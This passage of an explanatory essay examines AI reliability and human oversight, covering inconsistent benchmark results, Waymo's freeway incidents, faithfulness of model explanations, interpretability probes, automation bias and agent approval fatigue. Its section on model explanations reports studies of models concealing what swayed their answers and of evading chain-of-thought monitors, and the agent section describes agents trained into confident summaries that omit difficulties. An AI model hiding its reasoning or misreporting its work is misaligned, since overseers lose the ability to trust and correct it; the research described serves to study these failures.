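Some tests give less encouraging results. *CrossProjection* (2026) asked models to match places across different drawings of the same building. One model, Terra, answered 46 of 96 questions correctly in each of two rounds, but between rounds ten of its answers changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. Another, Sol, was shown two bedrooms that were almost mirror images and picked the same one in all 12 responses, although the question sometimes referred to the other. A supervisor who knew of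 Sol's mistake could allow for it, but one who saw only Terra's steady total would not realise that nobody could say which answers to check. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) makes the general point that if a model's results change from run to run, a test cannot predict its behaviour even under the conditions of the test.

### What the exam can and cannot show

The way Kelly and colleagues chose their questions limits what the scores mean. In May and June 2026 they tried each candidate question four times on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. They also required that the question be simple, that people could answer it without special knowledge, and that a model's failure would seem absurd.

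The exam leaves out easy questions that all five models always got right, so it overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. It may also miss faults of newer models, because a model released in the autumn could fail on a question that the spring models got right. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) has the same limits, because it took its questions from students who looked for easy tasks that models had failed around October 2025, and it then removed the ones that models solved easily. Google has invited the public to submit new failures, which should help keep its exam current.

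The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but that the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, below Astra's score. A person with that average whose errors fell at random would pass only about a fifth of the families.

*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that errors of visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 percent, and miscounted objects 23 percent. Part of the reason is that 316 of the 544 questions include an image, but the models were also at least about twice as likely to answer a question wrongly if it had an image. Letting them reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

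Critics of machine perception complain that machines register a scene accurately but miss its meaning. The failure here is somewhat different, because these models can often explain what a traffic jam is and then miscount the cars in it. But the exam has only four families on common sense and basic physics and two on cause and effect, so it provides little evidence about how well models use context. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) is closer to the critics' view. It argues that models which combine images and language can perceive the evidence and still fail to act on it.

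A supervisor also cannot rely on a model to flag its own doubtful answers. The Decoder's *Best multimodal models still can't crack 50 percent* describes a test from early 2026 in which models had to name exactly what a picture showed, such as a dog's breed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was right 47.4 percent of the time, but its stated confidence was 95 percent or higher in more than 85 percent of cases.

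### Waymo's cars and the freeway closures

None of these tests involves a moving scene in which an error could kill someone. Waymo's driverless cars deal with such scenes constantly and injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but they have had repeated trouble with roadworks on freeways. On November 5, 2026, three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

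Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) describes a widely viewed video of the Interstate 280 incident. The patrol had stopped traffic so someone could clear debris from the road. The Waymo sped past the stopped cars and tried to go around the patrol, at one point with its turn signal on, until several officers blocked it with their cars.

After the Tempe crash, the NTSB published the labels and predicted paths from the Uber car's software. The statements that Waymo and the state made in November contain no comparable data, so any account of what Waymo's software detected is partly guesswork.

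There is better evidence on similar incidents earlier in the year. On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. The company later recalled 3,871 vehicles. Jacobs's *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* reports that the recall filing gave two possible causes, which could also occur together. The software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or it may have wrongly prioritised avoiding another hazard.

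The first of those causes would be a failure to interpret the scene. Cars that pass between cones have probably detected them as objects. A driver also knows that a row of cones means the lane behind it is closed and that people may be working there. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove through a construction zone in May. He saw construction signs, lights and police in the distance while the car sped up. His account shows that a passenger could recognize the construction zone, but not what the car had registered.

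The Interstate 280 incident also has several possible explanations. The software may have classified the patrol cars as slow traffic and tried to overtake them, as would be reasonable with a slow lorry. It may have identified them as police cars without inferring that the police were ordering everyone to stay back. Or it may have recognised both the cars and the order but given more weight to something else. Better labels would help only in the first case.

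Waymo had foreseen this kind of trouble. When it opened its freeway service in November 2025, Pierre Kreitmann, one of its engineering directors, mentioned that construction and police activity can be different on freeways (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). After the spring incidents, Waymo planned software changes to help its cars detect construction zones, recognise when they were already inside one and behave better there. It resumed freeway rides in July, but the problem returned within four months (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). The company evidently misjudged whether it had fixed the fault.

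The ban is an example of how a regulator can use that kind of knowledge. It keeps the cars out of the conditions in which they fail until Waymo provides evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. The department can judge this evidence without deciding whether a car understands what a construction zone is.

### Asking a model for its reasons

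Supervisors could foresee more errors if they knew what a system had taken into account. They can ask a model that uses language, but its explanation may not match what produced the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models chose (A) more often on the new questions, even when it was wrong. In a second test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. In both tests, the models wrote plausible justifications for their wrong answers and almost never mentioned what had swayed them.

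Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They added a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39 percent. Both models are now well out of date, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

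A model can follow a hint without writing anything about it, but some tasks are too hard to do without written steps. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that a model has much more difficulty hiding what it is doing when it needs those steps to reach its answer. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long plan than about a quick judgment, and much perception is quick judgment. A model hardly needs written steps to label a shape as a bicycle, so its later account of why it did so deserves less trust.

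A model can give a sound explanation for a decision that isn't what caused it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) collected 237 written solutions to 79 hard physics questions from three leading models, so that the steps could be assessed as well as the results. An expert can check these steps without knowing anything about the network, which is enough for a physics problem because the only question is whether the argument works. Reviewing a loan refusal also requires knowing what caused it, because a model could give a sound reason for refusing an applicant when her postcode was the deciding factor.

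### Reading the network

Researchers can also look for causes inside the network, which consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number. They find which inputs make a neuron's number large, then change that number to see whether the output changes. If setting the numbers of the neurons that respond to snow to zero changed the system's answer from "wolf" to "husky", snow would be part of the reason it had answered "wolf", even if the system gave a different explanation.

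For years researchers struggled to interpret single neurons, which seemed to respond to unrelated things. From 2023 they had some success with combinations of neurons, which they called features. But Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes their disappointment with the results over the next two years. For example, a feature that seemed to stand for God might also respond to text that was only vaguely religious, or to text with no apparent connection.

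In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that single neurons are mostly readable after all. One neuron in an early image model was famous for responding to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it responds to a pointed, V-shaped outline found in both, and also in flames and foxes' faces. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his estimates for Qwen3-32B, a large open model, which count a neuron's positive and negative values separately. By this count, nearly 90 percent have one main function, about 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis and the figures as preliminary.

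Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also doubts such readings can guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron may do something different in combination with others. Many neurons also remain unexplained. Cammarata estimates from a sample that about 70 percent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an old model, have one main meaning, which leaves roughly 92,000 that do not.

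Virilio held that people would be totally excluded from the machine's imaginary. These findings suggest that the exclusion is not total, at least for networks whose internal workings researchers have been able to examine. Before a system goes into use, engineers can find some of what it responds to and test whether this affects its decisions. But much of this work takes months, and a driver or an officer with a few seconds to decide cannot do any of it.

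A simple technique called a linear probe could give them a little of this information in time. Suppose a network has three neurons, whose values average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when a construction zone is in view. A program multiplies each neuron's new value by its average and adds the results. Values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3 score 0.665, while values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.115. With a threshold of 0.4, the program would report a construction zone only in the first case. In a real network with many more neurons, the calculation would still take a tiny fraction of a second.

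If the probe indicated a construction zone while the car was speeding up, a supervisor would learn that the network had registered the zone and that the fault probably lay in what the software did next. But the probe is a classifier with a threshold, so it will miss some zones and raise some false alarms. It also detects only what somebody thought to look for beforehand.

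## Whether reviewers catch machine errors in the time they have

A probe that reports a construction zone helps only if the person who receives the report still knows how to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation gradually takes this ability away. She thought that as automatic controls improved, operators of industrial plants would get less practice and the cases left to them would become harder.

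### Why better automation leaves people less prepared

Designers often automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to specify. The operator handles the rest, which often means abnormal situations. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An operator who has only monitored the process for years may have lost this skill, and will usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

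People who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who only monitors the plant and must act at once has no time for this. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace this watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.

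Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking a person to check a computer that decides faster and weighs more factors than any person can. The person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. For failures that unfold within seconds, she thought only a reliable automatic response would work. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

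Later evidence supports her argument about skill, with some qualifications. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand flying had held up fairly well, even among those who rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

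*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to point out possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When working without the software, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the study does not show whether the doctors had lost skill or had got used to waiting for a prompt.

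### Four reasons why errors get through

Automation bias is only one reason why a reviewer might let an error through. The others need different remedies.

| Cause | What happens | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The reviewer accepts a wrong output although the evidence against it is available | The reviewer gets the same case right without the machine |
| Inattention | The reviewer is tired, distracted or looking elsewhere | The reviewer catches the error when rested and alert |
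| Lack of authority | The reviewer sees the error but cannot change the result, or is afraid to | The reviewer disagrees with the output but lets it stand |
| Lost skill | The reviewer no longer knows what a correct result looks like | The reviewer gets the case wrong even when alert and working alone |

In 2020, Britain's exam regulator, Ofqual, used a grading algorithm that gave about 40 percent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. As the EDPS notes, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, so more careful review by its members would not have helped.

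Researchers divide automation bias errors into two kinds: commission errors, in which someone follows a wrong instruction from the machine, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. An omission error can look like ordinary inattention, so an experiment needs a comparison group that works without the machine.

### Experiments in cockpits and clinics

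Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published such an experiment in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) calls it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were always accurate, and warned the aided group that the aid could be wrong. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The averages below come from the project's report to NASA (Skitka, *Automation*).

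| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The unaided students rarely missed the six events, so a general lack of attention cannot explain why the aided students missed so many. The aided group still did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses when the aid was right and losing about six when it was silent or wrong. At those rates, the aid would have stopped being useful if it had failed in about a fifth of all events, though people would probably trust an aid that failed that often less.

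On average, the students estimated that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so they did not simply believe it was perfect. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire to professional pilots. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check, but nearly all of them shut down an engine. Afterwards, the pilots wrote that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, pilots were also prone to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. A reviewer's honest account of what they checked may therefore mislead an investigator.

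In the best-known medical experiment, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, presented as coming from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

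| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not show how often wrong suggestions would mislead radiologists in a hospital, because the researchers made up the suggestions, far more of them were wrong than in real clinical systems, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. The table also compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the gap exists because right suggestions helped.

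Sánchez describes a smaller experiment with a better comparison, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it.

Experts are sometimes unaffected by a machine's errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels, in brain scans, some of which an AI had marked wrongly. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 percent of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable when they read them without the AI, but only 23.3 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 percent as unremarkable both with and without the AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

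In another experiment in Sánchez's review, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI. A mistaken second opinion from a person could therefore mislead a reviewer about as much as a machine error.

### When a person and a machine do better together

Ben Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied risk scores like those that courts use to decide whether to release defendants before trial. They paid online participants to predict what defendants would do, and showed some of them an algorithm's score. Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. In response to the score, they also tended to raise their estimates of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

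In a second study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen added loan decisions and tried several ways of presenting the score. Some improved performance, but under all of them participants could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. The participants were not judges or loan officers, who have more training but also more cases to get through.

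*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Its effect sizes are in Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The losses were in tasks where people chose between set options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, people with AI did better on average than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.19), but this could have been chance.

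The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from one set of experiments:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
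| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the machine. For example, someone who cannot recognise fake reviews has little basis for overruling software that detects them.

In these results, when the AI was more accurate than people, people working with it did worse than the AI alone but much better than people alone. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far in *Humanwashing* when they infer that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. A hospital will often improve its results by giving AI assistance to doctors who had worked without it, but may worsen them by adding a doctor to check a more accurate machine. Lawmakers often rely on human oversight in the second situation.

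The experiments may also underestimate what people can learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) found that the typical study in this collection gave people about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, people and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the average was positive (*g* = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero. Because no study had varied feedback, other differences between the studies could explain the result.

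### When a reviewer adds more errors than they remove

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them, or 5 percent, wrong. A reviewer catches 40 percent of the errors, which leaves 30, but also wrongly overturns 3 percent of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 28.5 errors on average. The total is then 58.5, so review has raised the error rate from 5 percent to 5.85 percent.

Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

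*c × e > w × (1 − e)*

In the example, *w* must be below 0.4 × 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 2.1 percent. The limit becomes stricter as the system improves, even if the reviewer still catches 40 percent of errors:

| System's error rate | Wrongful overrides must stay below |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.04% |

A reviewer who improved a poor system's results may worsen those of its better replacement. The reviewer may also catch a smaller share of errors as they become rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

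The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but often they are not. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful override, review in the 5 percent example is worthwhile as long as the reviewer overturns fewer than about 21 percent of correct decisions. This could justify a cautious reviewer in cancer screening, where a missed case is much worse than a false alarm. A reviewer who approves everything unread leaves the error rate at 5 percent, so the organisation gains nothing by paying for the review.

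### What happens when time is short

Few of these experiments varied how much time reviewers had. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues did so in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), a study of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. People who had more time were less likely to stay with an AI's wrong suggestion. When total time was limited, spending more of it on cases where the AI was less confident helped. That works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

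Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds helped most, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the help differently from those who did not. An interface that works well in an unhurried test may therefore work less well when reviewers are rushed.

Reviewers also speed up without a deadline. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment spent less time on each mammogram as the session went on. They may have been growing careless or just getting used to the software, and the reading times alone cannot show which.

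None of these experiments tested reviews as short as the 1.2 seconds reported at Cigna or the 20 seconds reported for Lavender. No experiment is needed to show that a doctor cannot read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. Whether a reviewer can catch errors in 20 seconds depends on what they have to check, so a test of the actual task is more useful than a general rule.

### Green's and Elish's objections

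Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He concluded that the policies therefore do harm, because they give a false sense of security about flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by pointing to the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any planned human review works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which is sensible because reviewers did poorly in many of the experiments. But it requires a political body to assess technical evidence, and Green designed it for governments.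 A bank or an insurer would need a different approving body, such as a regulator.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator, such as a reviewer, can absorb the blame for a failure even when they had little control. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

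Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the airline and the manufacturer had helped create the conditions for them. Bainbridge had described this kind of situation in 1983, in which people must take over from automation with little practice at manual control.

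Elish's idea partly fits the Tempe crash. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been watching a television show, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But nobody at Uber was charged for removing the second crew member or for the software's failure to allow for jaywalkers. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

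### AI agents and approval fatigue

AI agents often ask for permission during a task, which multiplies the number of decisions that need review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they gradually lose the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. Experienced programmers, for example, may assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct because it passes the tests.

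Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers count approvals as successes when training an agent, tired users will reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as a confident summary that leaves out the difficulties. The next version will then produce more such summaries, and users will check even less. The paper cites evidence for parts of this loop, including research in which people preferred AI models that flattered them, but it does not demonstrate the whole loop.

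Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 percent of the agent's permission requests. This figure is consistent with approval fatigue but does not prove it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 93 percent if that share of the requests were harmless. To tell the difference, someone would have to check how many of the approved requests users should have refused.

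Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found more mixed results. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. They seem to have moved from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in when necessary (on the loop).

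This is some evidence for an objection Mitchell and colleagues consider, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. The study of interruptions cannot settle the disagreement, because it measures how often users stepped in but not how many errors they missed.

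### How well the remedies work

Defenders of human oversight reply that most of these failures come from badly designed jobs, which organisations can improve. The evidence is better for some improvements than for others.

**Training.** Skitka's group tested several remedies with 144 students, again in the flight simulator. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong instructions, while those taught about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.59. Just telling students they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" next to each one. None of the training reduced the number of events students missed when the aid was silent. This suggests that the awareness of automation bias required by the AI Act helps with one kind of error but leaves many mistakes.

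More recent evidence also suggests that training is not enough. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without them. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped.

In Skitka's experiment, crews of two missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. The second person also had multiplication problems to solve, and both looked at the same screen. Reviewers who judge a case separately, without seeing each other's answers, might do better.

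In the study by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested interfaces designed to make people think before accepting an AI's answer, for example by having them decide for themselves before they saw it. These interfaces reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. They also take time to use, so an employer that adds them without reducing caseloads may only encourage reviewers to click through without thinking.

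Interface changes cannot fix every problem with review work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and did not know whether their corrections changed anything. A filter for choosing which conversations to read made the work more interesting, and a way to share examples gave the tutors a sense of community. However, they remained unsure whether their corrections mattered. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once, so there was little effect for a new interface to show.

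**Workload.** The strongest evidence for a redesigned job comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and normally only the highest-risk images went to two radiologists. Sánchez reports these results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
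|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the number of readings by 44 percent. The small difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the faster process missed more cancers. The trial shows that people and software can do better than people alone when the organisation directs human attention to where it is most likely to be useful. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, and it does not show that radiologists caught the software's errors especially well.

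Sending reviewers fewer repetitive alerts may help too. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became less likely to accept a computer's reminders as they received more of them per visit, especially repeated ones. The clinicians were ignoring the machine, which is the opposite of automation bias, but approval fatigue could have a similar cause. Mitchell and colleagues suggest grouping an agent's related actions into a single review and having software check anything that needs no judgment. They also recommend breaks and rotation between tasks, which is consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display.

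Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand briefly each shift or, where that was impossible, practise on a simulator. Operators cannot rehearse unforeseen faults, so training for them has to teach general ways of solving problems. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes a similar proposal for office workers who use AI. A lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts, for example, would still draft some herself. The Polish colonoscopy results make this a reasonable precaution, although they do not show how much practice would be enough.

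An employer can plant known errors among a reviewer's cases and count how many the reviewer catches, as long as software removes them before they affect anyone. Airports already do this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then telling the screener that the weapon was not real. This measures screeners' performance, gives them feedback and makes targets less rare. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted may reduce that problem. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, but warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results for other purposes.

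If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate is probably between about 26 and 55 percent. The employer also needs to know how often the reviewer overturns correct decisions, and measuring that takes far more cases. Distinguishing a rate of 3 percent from the 2.1 percent limit in the earlier example would take well over 1,000 correct decisions. The same method could show how much time a review needs. A bank could plant similar errors in loan files, give officers six minutes for some files, two minutes for others and 45 seconds for the rest, and see when they start to miss the errors.
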